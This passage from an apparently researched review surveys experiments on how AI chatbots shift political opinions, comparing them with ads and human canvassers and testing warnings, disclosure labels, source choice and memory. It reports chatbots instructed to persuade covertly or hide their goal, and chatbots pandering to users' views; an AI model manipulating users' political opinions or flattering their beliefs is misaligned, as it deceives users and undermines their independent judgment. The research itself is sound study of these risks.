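| Presidential ad | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Whole gap between conversation and ad | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Part between conversation and static text | 2.9 (38%) | 3.6 (39%) |
| Part between static text and ad | 4.9 (62%) | 5.7 (61%) |

About three-fifths of the gap therefore existed before anyone had a conversation. The other two-fifths is an upper estimate of what interaction contributes, because the conversations also took longer and contained more material than the text.

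The two gains look more unequal when expressed as ratios. GPT-4.5's text had nearly six times the effect of an ad, and conversation had about one and a half times the effect of the text.

Length can't explain much of the large difference in effect between a text and an ad, because a 200-word text takes about as long to read as one or two campaign ads take to watch. It could explain some of the difference between a text and a nine-minute conversation. Attention may explain part of the difference between texts and ads, since reading could demand more attention than watching a video. But participants in both kinds of experiment agreed to take a survey and saw what the researchers gave them, so their attention differed less than that of a chatbot user and someone scrolling past an ad.

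The outcome measured matters more. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the position the text had just defended. Coppock and colleagues asked how much people liked a presidential candidate, and one ad addresses only a small part of what shapes that opinion.

Changes in opinion may not show which message would change behavior most. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, one set of conversations raised the share of people signing a petition by 12.8 percentage points. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the ones that changed opinions most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. People who felt they had learned more tended to change their opinions more, but there was no similar pattern for their actions.

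The most important difference is probably the topic. Most voters already had firm views of Clinton and Trump, but for their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues chose policies with moderate public support so that opinions could shift in either direction.

### Chatbots that argued about candidates

If the subject matters that much, chatbots should have much smaller effects on opinions about presidential candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this during the 2024 US presidential campaign. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

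Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, summarize the result as a rise of about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale in support for the chatbot's candidate. That is about twice the effect of a 2016 campaign ad, while the effect of Hackenburg's average chatbot was almost eight times that of the ad. Comparing chatbots and ads on the same subject removes most of the apparent gap between them.

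People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved further than the candidate's supporters. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes. The older ad experiments had again suggested the right direction but too small a shift, no more than about 1 point toward the other party's candidate. Supporters had less room to move, although the conversations did make them more likely to say they would vote.

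Voting intentions changed less than opinions of the candidates. Among people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose 2.1 percentage points. Among those who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot, the share for Trump rose 1.4 points. Campaign ads had moved voting intentions by 0.7 or 0.8 points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential races. The chatbot figures are before-and-after changes, so the comparison with ads is only approximate. Lin and colleagues also compared the two groups and found differences of 3.1 points in intentions to vote for Harris and 2.2 in intentions to vote for Trump, but each difference combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates.

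The same kind of experiment produced larger effects in other elections. In Canada in 2025, the two opposing chatbots left people 8 to 10 percentage points apart in their voting intentions. In Poland the difference was 6 to 9 points. Voters' minds may be unusually hard to change in an American presidential race, whether with an ad or a chatbot.

In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues tested a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai report effects of at least 10 points on the 100-point scale, several times as large as those for Harris and Trump. Kalla and Broockman had also found that ordinary campaigning has larger effects on ballot measures than on candidates. The older research therefore predicted which chatbot experiment would find the larger effect, though it underestimated both.

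These results also suggest how the benefit of conversation might carry over from one subject to another. If conversation adds about 3 points whatever the subject, a presidential ad's 1.2-point effect should become roughly 4 points in a conversation. If it multiplies the effect by 1.5, the result should be 1.8 points. The observed effect, 2 to 3 points, falls between these predictions but closer to the second. Multiplying is therefore the better rough rule, although the ad and the chatbot also differed in content and length.

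Lin and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether using facts makes a chatbot more persuasive. When they told the Canadian chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on voting for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. They found no significant difference for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or for either of the Polish candidates.

### Frontier models and human advocates on video

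Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with videos of human advocates, which are closer to real campaign material than AI-written text is. In August 2025, they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower in-state tuition rates at state colleges. A video of a human advocate raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four leading models of the time raised it by 20.3 points on average.

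These are changes in the share of people who support a policy, so they aren't comparable with the scale points in the table above. Within the experiment, though, the video had two-thirds of the chatbots' effect, even though viewers couldn't ask it questions. Hackenburg's static texts achieved almost the same proportion.

On the minimum wage, the chatbots had a larger advantage. They raised opposition to a $15 minimum by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video of a human advocate. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault made the video appear as a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le instead estimated its effect by adjusting the 9.7-point result from an earlier experiment for differences between the two groups of participants.

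In that earlier experiment, an older model did about as well as human advocates. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that newer models have become more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Their results support that conclusion for these two issues but don't show that conversation is the reason. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. A video or text containing everything the chatbot wrote might have narrowed the gap.

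A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on people who disagreed with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of supporters by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The effect varied too much between models for the chat format alone to explain the benefit.

These experiments also complicate the explanation based on information density. Chen, Kalla and Le used Hackenburg's facts prompt in their first experiment, and found no overall benefit from asking for facts in either experiment. In the second, asking for facts raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers didn't change opinions more. Chen, Kalla and Le rated how prominent such evidence was, while Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, so both findings could be right. But a forecaster can't assume that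 asking any model for more facts will make it more persuasive.

### Is human conversation a better precedent?

Since a chatbot talks with people, experiments on human conversation may predict its effects better than experiments on ads or broadcasts. In deep canvassing, the best-known method of persuading people through conversation, a canvasser asks about a person's views and experiences and listens before making a case. In a 2016 field experiment, Broockman and Kalla reported that door-to-door conversations lastingly reduced prejudice against transgender people.

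Chatbots don't seem to persuade people well by asking questions and listening. Hackenburg and colleagues tested deep canvassing as one of eight prompts, and it did significantly worse than telling the model to be persuasive. Argyle's motivational interview, which also relied on questions and listening, did poorly too. Deep canvassing may still work when humans do it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may find an AI less empathetic, which would weaken any method that depends on feeling heard.

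*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Humans and AI models tried to persuade British adults about policies in the same kind of text chat, and the researchers then measured opinions on a 0-to-100 scale. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The control group talked with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

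| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 14 |

These human results are a much better guide to chatbots than the effect of a presidential ad. They range from about 5 to 10 points, and Hackenburg's average chatbot in the earlier study moved people by 9.4. The subjects and questions were also similar, so the format of the exchange isn't the only reason the results match. A 200-word AI text moved people by 6 to 7 points, about as much as a professional canvasser did and more than an ordinary person did. The two studies used different policies, but the comparison suggests that being able to reply isn't enough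 to make someone more persuasive than a good static message.

Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI could still respond to whatever the user said, so the advantage must have come from something the limits removed. That was most likely the volume of information, although slower replies could also give people more time to think of objections.

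Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. But the debaters' results suggest that other things matter too. Coaching increased their claims by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. They were then as persuasive as the limited AI, which made more than twice as many claims. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or answered objections better.

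Storytelling and listening didn't make human persuaders as persuasive as AI. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based mainly on facts.

A forecaster who uses human conversation as the precedent still has to choose conversations about the same subject. Working America's canvassers spoke with voters face to face, yet they were far more persuasive in a primary than late in a general election. The 2026 text chats are a good guide to chatbots that argue about policy, but a forecast based on them would probably overestimate how much a human or a chatbot could help a presidential candidate.

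## Does knowing or suspecting that a chatbot is biased protect users?

Telling users that a chatbot favors the other party or is trying to change their minds makes them harder to persuade, but in conversation experiments about half or more of the persuasive effect remained after such warnings. Telling people only that they are talking to an AI, or that AI can be biased, made almost no difference. This matters for comparisons with older media, because people who see a campaign ad usually know that it is meant to win their vote and which side paid for it.

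### What media research predicts

Research on source credibility goes back to Carl Hovland, who also ran the wartime experiments with army radio programs. Its basic idea is that people believe a message more when they think its source knows the subject and has no reason to mislead them.

A source's party also affects its credibility, but people can distrust a source much more than they resist its message. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on Americans' views of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 10 scale points more than one from the other party, and Democrats 13 points more. Hearing from their own party's messenger instead of the other party's raised support for the technology by only about 4 points.

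Party cues seem to matter more when a message is mainly an endorsement. In the pandemic experiments reported in *Endorsements vs. information*, endorsements by partisan figures often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and one from Donald Trump polarized responses. Nonpartisan information rarely had these effects.

According to the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, people learn to recognize attempts to influence them and become more critical when they notice one. A campaign ad is easy to recognize as an attempt to persuade. But when someone asks a covertly biased chatbot what covenant marriage is, the reply doesn't look like persuasion because it answers their own question.

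Suspicion isn't a reliable guide to bias, though. In the hostile media effect, partisans on both sides see the same neutral coverage as slanted against them. *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* reports that readers rated news articles as less biased when the articles agreed with their politics. A user may therefore distrust an even-handed chatbot and miss the slant of one that shares their views.

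In the same experiment, a warning made readers more aware of biased reporting but didn't change their opinions on the topic. The article's position hadn't measurably changed their opinions either, so there was no detectable persuasion for the warning to prevent.

These defenses could all be weaker against a chatbot because of the machine heuristic, the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar's term for a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are objective and accurate. Someone who assumes this has little reason to look for a party or a motive behind an answer. But not everyone makes this assumption. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people who trusted AI less thought an automated fact-checker was more biased, and their own position on the issue influenced that judgment more.

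Older research suggests that labeling a chatbot as AI should do little to reduce persuasion and might even increase it. Telling users the chatbot's party or purpose should reduce persuasion but not eliminate it.

### Telling people that ChatGPT favors the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a warning about partisan bias. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, which argued for the economists' view under instructions to be persuasive but not to make up evidence.

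Before the chat, the researchers randomly assigned people to see one of four screens. One was blank. Another said that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. A "light" warning said that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party, so its answers might too. A "heavy" warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photo of him with a politician from the opposing party. Democrats read about Altman's $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund, while Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler. The researchers could use these two true stories to make the same chatbot look hostile to either party.

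Agreement with the misconception fell by 30 scale points among people who received no warning, 23 among those who received the light warning, and 21.5 among those who received the heavy one. The heavy warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 40%. Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the heavy one.

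The 30 points are a before-and-after change, so some of that change may not be persuasion. If 5 of the 30 points would have happened anyway, the heavy warning would have removed 8.5 of the remaining 25, or 34% of the persuasion.

To find out how the conversations changed, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare 2,010 transcripts in pairs and judge which user was more argumentative or more dismissive. People who had seen the heavy warning wrote and argued more. They showed little sign of giving up on the conversation or dismissing the chatbot's points. This is what motivated reasoning theorists would expect, but the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect despite the extra arguing.

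The warnings worked about as well on weak partisans as on strong ones. Their effect was larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The heavy warning also reduced people's general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations.

A 28% reduction falls between the results of two earlier experiments that DiGiuseppe and Robison discuss, neither of which used chatbots. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found in 2023 that policy arguments were just as persuasive when people knew that their party's leader disagreed. In 2025, Jin Woo Kim found that information about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, normally moved people by 6 percentage points, but by only 3 when Kim first made their party identity more prominent and then delivered the information rudely.

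The warning also had a downside, because ChatGPT was defending views that most economists share, and people who resisted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief. A warning like this protects people only when the chatbot is misleading them.

### Disclosing that it is an AI, or what it is trying to do

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required that people be told when they are talking to an AI. Experiments suggest that disclosure does little to limit persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly between messages labeled as written by an expert AI model, messages labeled as written by a human policy expert, and messages with no label.

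Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, repeated the test in conversation. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that used the facts prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The conversations covered 60 policy issues on which the earlier chatbots had been fairly persuasive. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 scale points in a group that got no disclosure, and by 13.1 points in a group that saw an official "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it.

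The experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small effect of the label. The label most likely had so little effect because it gave people no new information. When the researchers asked participants what they had been talking to, 98% to 99% in every group said an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who hadn't seen a label remembered seeing one.

The third group saw the same label plus a notice that began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The notice stated the position the chatbot would defend, quoted part of its instructions and disclosed that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal. Opinions in this group moved by 6.3 points, half as much as without a disclosure and 6.8 points less than in the group that saw only the AI label (interval 4.4 to 9.3).

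People who saw the notice said they looked for more flaws in the chatbot's arguments and thought of more counterarguments. They found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They sent slightly more messages than people without a disclosure (an average of 3.4 versus 3.0). In both this experiment and the one on party bias, people who received the strongest warning engaged more with the chatbot, and their opinions shifted less.

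Because the notice contained several pieces of information, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which one mattered most. Learning that a chatbot has instructions to hide its purpose might discredit it more than learning the purpose alone. The experiment also required people to chat for at least two rounds, but someone who saw such a notice on a real website could leave.

### Do general warnings work?

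An operator who hides a chatbot's slant probably won't publish its instructions, so a warning that applies to any chatbot would be more practical. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They told participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue.

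In one experiment, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, they discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. The chatbots argued against people's starting positions, or in a random direction if they began near the middle. The warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In the Grok experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference. Unlike the warning about party, these warnings had no detectable effect on trust in AI.

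"About half" is a rough figure. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in scale points, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction would be only about a quarter. The two calculations weight the two experiments and their topics differently. The 8.4-point average is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

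| What people learned before the chat | Experiment | Opinion change without it, in scale points | Opinion change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems may be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 30 | 29 |
| ChatGPT leans toward the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 30 | 23 |
| the same, with details about OpenAI's head | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 30 | 21.5 |
| the chat partner is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 | 13.1 |
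| this chatbot has orders to change your opinion | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| chatbots can have orders to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 8.4 | about 4 to 6 |

Two of these warnings were general, but only Orchinik and Rand's worked. It said that someone might be using the chatbot to manipulate people. The other warning, tested in an early version of the party-bias paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), described possible bias in AI systems as a flaw that developers are trying to fix. It reduced persuasion by less than one scale point. The persuasion knowledge model would predict this difference, since only Orchinik and Rand's warning is about an attempt to persuade. But the experiments also differed in their topics and AI models, so this explanation is tentative.

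Research on a writing tool gives more reason for doubt. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people took part in experiments that involved writing short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some of them got autocomplete suggestions that favored one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, their opinions moved almost half a point toward the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12% of the scale's range. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

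Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the autocomplete's bias either beforehand or afterwards, and that "nothing helped." Perhaps people don't think of autocomplete as someone arguing with them, so they have nothing obvious to argue against. The disclaimer's wording could also have mattered, since it resembled the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

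Warnings about mistakes can sometimes help, however. In the medical experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers emphasized the AI's risk of error rather than its accuracy. This may not carry over to political bias, because a one-sided political answer may contain no errors.

### Chatbots with visible politics

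Users can also learn about a chatbot's politics from the chatbot itself. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans describe their position on an issue of their choice. Each person then discussed the issue with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers varied the chatbot's party and its position separately, which is hard to do with real partisans.

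Compared with a chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, an agreeing chatbot from the other party made people feel 4.3 points warmer toward that party on a 100-point scale, and a disagreeing chatbot from their own party made them feel 2.3 points cooler toward their own party.

People's positions on the issue didn't detectably change in any group, even when the chatbot disagreed with them. This was true whichever party the chatbot claimed to represent, so the experiment can't show whether a party label weakens persuasion. Persuading people was hard here because they had picked the issue themselves and were rating a summary of their own stated view.

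Many people also missed the disagreement. Among those the chatbot argued against, 46% didn't recognize that it mostly disagreed with them when it spoke for their own party, and 37% didn't when it spoke for the other party. Kim and colleagues think the chatbot's polite tone may be the reason. A hidden slant on an unfamiliar subject should be even harder to notice than open disagreement with an opinion people have just written down.

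The chatbots' politics were easier to see in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), but they still made little difference. In the main experiment, 412 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines, then checked them with a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, both running on GPT-5.1. The instructions named typical sources for each chatbot, such as *Mother Jones* or Breitbart, and the chat window marked left-leaning sources in blue and right-leaning ones in red.

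Trust in a headline rose by 23 scale points when a chatbot correctly called it true and fell by about 20 when the chatbot correctly called it false. Trust in true headlines rose only negligibly more when the chatbot shared the user's politics. The chatbot's politics mattered somewhat more for true headlines that favored the other side, which gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed far from the user's views. Its politics made no detectable difference for false headlines.

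People also followed the chatbots' verdicts when those verdicts were wrong. Trust in a true headline fell by 24 points if the chatbot called it false, and trust in a false headline rose by 11 points if the chatbot called it true. People rated each headline before and after the verdict, but rating it twice can't explain these changes, because they went in opposite directions depending on the verdict.

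He et al. suggest that the machine heuristic may explain why users overlooked the chatbots' politics. That is possible, but they didn't test it, and Wood and Porter had already found that factual corrections work on both liberals and conservatives when no machine is involved. Both chatbots also had instructions to cite independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. Users could see that a chatbot favored certain newspapers and still have little reason to think its verdict was wrong. People given the warning about ChatGPT, by contrast, were told that its answers might be slanted against their own party.

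### Why didn't noticing the bias help?

Fisher and colleagues found that the opinions of users who noticed a chatbot's bias shifted as much as those of users who didn't, which seems to conflict with the warning experiments. But users weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, and the sample was too small to detect an effect of the size that DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

About 100 people from each party used a slanted chatbot. If half of them noticed, the standard error of the difference between the two halves would be roughly

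√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 standard deviations

The heavy warning about ChatGPT had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations. With groups of this size, a real effect that large would be statistically significant only about one time in five. The lack of a difference is therefore only weak evidence that noticing bias doesn't help.

The results may also conflict less than they seem because noticing bias is different from receiving a warning. Fisher's participants said only whether the AI had seemed biased, and a general message about bias didn't protect ChatGPT users either. The successful warnings identified a party or a motive to be suspicious of. They also came before the conversation, so people could question the first answer, while someone who becomes suspicious after four messages has already read them without that suspicion.

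None of the warning experiments used a chatbot quite like Fisher's, which gave slanted information without instructions to persuade. The autocomplete tool is probably the closest match, since people used it for help and its slant was hidden. Warnings failed in that case, so they might be less effective against a covertly biased chatbot than against one that argues openly.

An ad's effect may already be reduced because some viewers know its purpose and resist it. If that knowledge removes 28% to 50% of the persuasion, as the more effective warnings did, the same message without it would be about 1.4 to 2 times as persuasive. The effect of an average presidential ad would rise from 1.2 scale points to between 1.7 and 2.4. Potter and colleagues found an effect of 1.5 to 2.3 points from chatbots with a latent slant toward Biden. The similarity could be a coincidence, because their chatbots also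 had the advantages of conversation and more time.

Lin and colleagues' chatbots raised support for Harris or Trump by 2 to 3 points even though users knew the model would try to persuade them. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that hid its purpose might have moved them further.

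## What changes when people choose their source and ask their own questions?

Almost every experiment described so far gave people a message they hadn't chosen. Outside a survey, a Republican can skip MSNBC, a liberal cable news channel, and someone who finds politics dull can skip the news entirely. Forced exposure can therefore exaggerate a source's influence, because the people it would persuade may never see it. The exaggeration seems substantial for partisan news but is probably smaller for a covertly biased chatbot, since users can't deliberately avoid a slant they don't know about. But chatbot users also decide what to ask, and the answers often shift toward the users' existing views.

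### Experiments with a choice of news

An article could shift the opinions of people who avoid the news by 4 scale points and have no effect on regular news readers. An experiment that assigned it to everyone would show a clear average effect, but on a news site it would have no effect because only the regular readers would open it.

In work published in 2013, the political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson used two experimental designs to account for viewers' choice of program. In the first, they randomly assigned half the participants a liberal, conservative or entertainment program and let the other half pick one of the three. Comparing the halves shows how much choice dilutes the effect on the audience as a whole. It can't show the effect on people who would pick a particular program, because the researchers didn't ask the assigned half what they would have picked. In the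 second design, they asked participants which program they would pick, then assigned programs at random regardless of the answer. This let them estimate the effect separately for people who preferred each program, as long as stated preferences match what people would really watch.

De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the enemy*, combined the two designs. They asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network, a cooking channel. Participants then did some unrelated questions and tasks, to keep this answer from influencing later choices. Next, the researchers randomly assigned half of them to choose one of three articles to read, and gave the other half an article picked at random. The half who were given an article provide the treatment effects, and the half who chose show how often people read what they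 had said they would.

The researchers made the political articles by editing real online stories about legalizing marijuana until they were nearly identical, apart from passages arguing against legalization (Fox) or for it (MSNBC). They chose marijuana because the parties were fairly close on it. The Food Network articles were about groceries.

| Choice of article | Fox News | MSNBC | Food Network |
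|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 24% | 45% | 31% |
| Republicans | 61% | 12% | 28% |
| No party preference | 34% | 23% | 42% |

Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about marijuana and drug policy, which the researchers combined into one scale. In the random half, reading Fox rather than MSNBC made people more conservative by 4 scale points if they preferred the Food Network, 3.5 if they preferred Fox, and 1.8 if they preferred MSNBC. The 1.8-point shift could be noise, and so could the difference between 1.8 and 3.5. All three figures compare two opposing articles, so the effect of a single article would probably be smaller.

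Weighting these effects by the share of people who chose each source gives an average of about 3.1 points, roughly what an ordinary forced-exposure experiment would have found. Of that, 1.2 points come from people who would rather have read about groceries, so nearly two-fifths of the measured persuasion would disappear if people could choose. The true share is probably higher, because the options offered made politics unusually hard to avoid. In a pretest with several entertainment options, such a large majority chose entertainment that the full experiment would have needed far more participants.

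Choice also explains most of the difference between the two news audiences. People who chose Fox gave answers 16 points more conservative than people who chose MSNBC. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues estimate that if each group had read the other's article, the gap would have shrunk by about a third, to just over 10 points. So each outlet could persuade some of the other's readers, but those readers usually choose to read something else.

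### Stated preferences and browsing records

People who name Fox in a survey may not actually read it. Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues ran an experiment of the same kind in February 2018, reported in *Media Measurement Matters*, with 3,513 adults, nearly all of whom had let comScore record their web browsing. The records covered an average of 264 visits to news sites per person. The researchers used them to work out how much news each person read and how far it leaned left or right.

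Fox and MSNBC could each persuade people who mostly preferred entertainment, whether the researchers grouped people by stated preference or by browsing. For people who followed partisan news, the two measures gave different results. The other side's outlet seemed able to change their opinions when the researchers used stated preference. When they used browsing, people with the most one-sided reading hardly changed their opinions, and any change came mainly from outlets on their own side.

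One explanation is that some people name Fox to express loyalty to their party but read mostly mainstream sites. These people may be open to an MSNBC article in a way that daily readers of conservative news are not. The browsing records also have limits, since they miss television and depend on outside ratings of each site's slant.

The experiment was also small for this purpose, so "hardly moved" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 1,757 people got a randomly chosen article, so an even split would leave about 200 for each combination of article and audience. If opinions varied as much as in the marijuana experiment, a test with groups that size would miss a real effect of 3.5 points more than half the time.

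Still, the finding suggests that cross-party messages probably affect the heaviest news consumers less than partisans in general. The regular Fox viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN were among these heavy consumers, and their attitudes on broad issues didn't change.

### Choosing a chatbot

People tend to choose a chatbot that shares their politics when they can see which way it leans. In a second experiment, He and colleagues let 293 Americans choose between the left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checking chatbots from their main study, after showing them examples of the news outlets each one used. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

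People favored their own side's chatbot about as strongly as they favored their own side's news. In the marijuana experiment, among people who chose one of the two political articles, about 65% of Democrats chose MSNBC and about 84% of Republicans chose Fox. Conservatives chose their side's chatbot at a lower rate than Republicans chose Fox, while liberals chose theirs at a higher rate than Democrats chose MSNBC. The two samples and the options offered differed too much to say why.

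If people choose chatbots that share their politics, that would limit how far an openly slanted chatbot could shift opinion across party lines. Suppose a right-leaning chatbot would move liberals by 4 points if they all used it. If only 11% of them use it, and they respond as other liberals would, the average shift among all liberals is less than half a point.

A hidden slant removes this protection. People can't choose a chatbot based on a bias that its operator hasn't disclosed, and they may choose one because it is free or came with their phone. People who preferred the Food Network could avoid cable news, but they may well use a chatbot for recipes and then ask it about a ballot measure. Once someone has asked a political question, forced exposure is a more realistic model of a covertly biased chatbot than of Fox News.

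Some people may not want political information from AI at all. *Can AI-attributed news challenge partisan news selection?* reports an experiment in which 2,011 Americans judged news stories from different sources. They rated stories attributed to AI as negatively as stories from the other political side's outlets, both on trustworthiness and on whether they would read them. But people who open a chatbot to ask a question have already chosen to use AI, unlike people who come across an AI byline on a news story.

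Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots, two of them overtly political. If more people move to such products, partisan sorting could become as important for chatbots as it is for cable channels.

### Choosing the question

Every viewer of a television program sees the same thing, but a chatbot writes a new answer to each question, so users' politics can affect the answers they get through how they word their questions. When the questions in *Framing the Narrative* used opposing terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", the models' answers differed in the direction the terms suggested, by an average of 0.74 on a five-point scale, or 18.5 points on a 0–100 scale.

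Opposing premises had a larger effect. For example, a question about immigration policy might first mention either pressure on public services or immigrants' contribution to economic growth. Answers to such pairs of questions differed by 1.14, or 28.5 scale points. Part of this difference may reflect agreement with the premise in the models' answers rather than a change in position on the policy.

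These numbers measure what models wrote, not how users' opinions changed or how often real people ask loaded questions. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, most people just asked what the policy was. Someone who has never heard of covenant marriage doesn't know enough to ask a loaded question about it. Users' wording should therefore matter most on familiar issues, where people use their side's vocabulary. On obscure issues, where people are easiest to persuade, users do little to steer the answer, so the chatbot's own slant can have more effect.

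Users can also steer the conversation with follow-up questions. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a language model play five kinds of American, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. These simulated users talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, expressing opinions without naming their ideology.

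*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources and expressed different confidence in the same facts depending on the user. The effect was strongest for users with the most extreme views.

Ordinary conversations probably show less of this, because the simulated users had instructions to win the chatbot over and to stop only when they thought they had succeeded or never would. Most people who ask about vaccines don't keep arguing until the chatbot agrees with them.

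*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 150,000 simulated debates with four openly available language models. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than arguments from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it would burden workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as government overreach. A model's latent slant can therefore affect whose reasons it endorses as well as which side it takes. Further training on different political text could largely erase this pattern or reverse it.

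### What the chatbot remembers

A chatbot may also adjust its answer to things the user mentioned weeks earlier. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, draws on past conversations without being asked. To measure the political effect, Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states just before the 2026 midterm elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports the results.

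A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions asked where the Senate candidates stood on an issue, and others asked whom to vote for. Two AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so a single pair of answers would differ even if memory had no effect.

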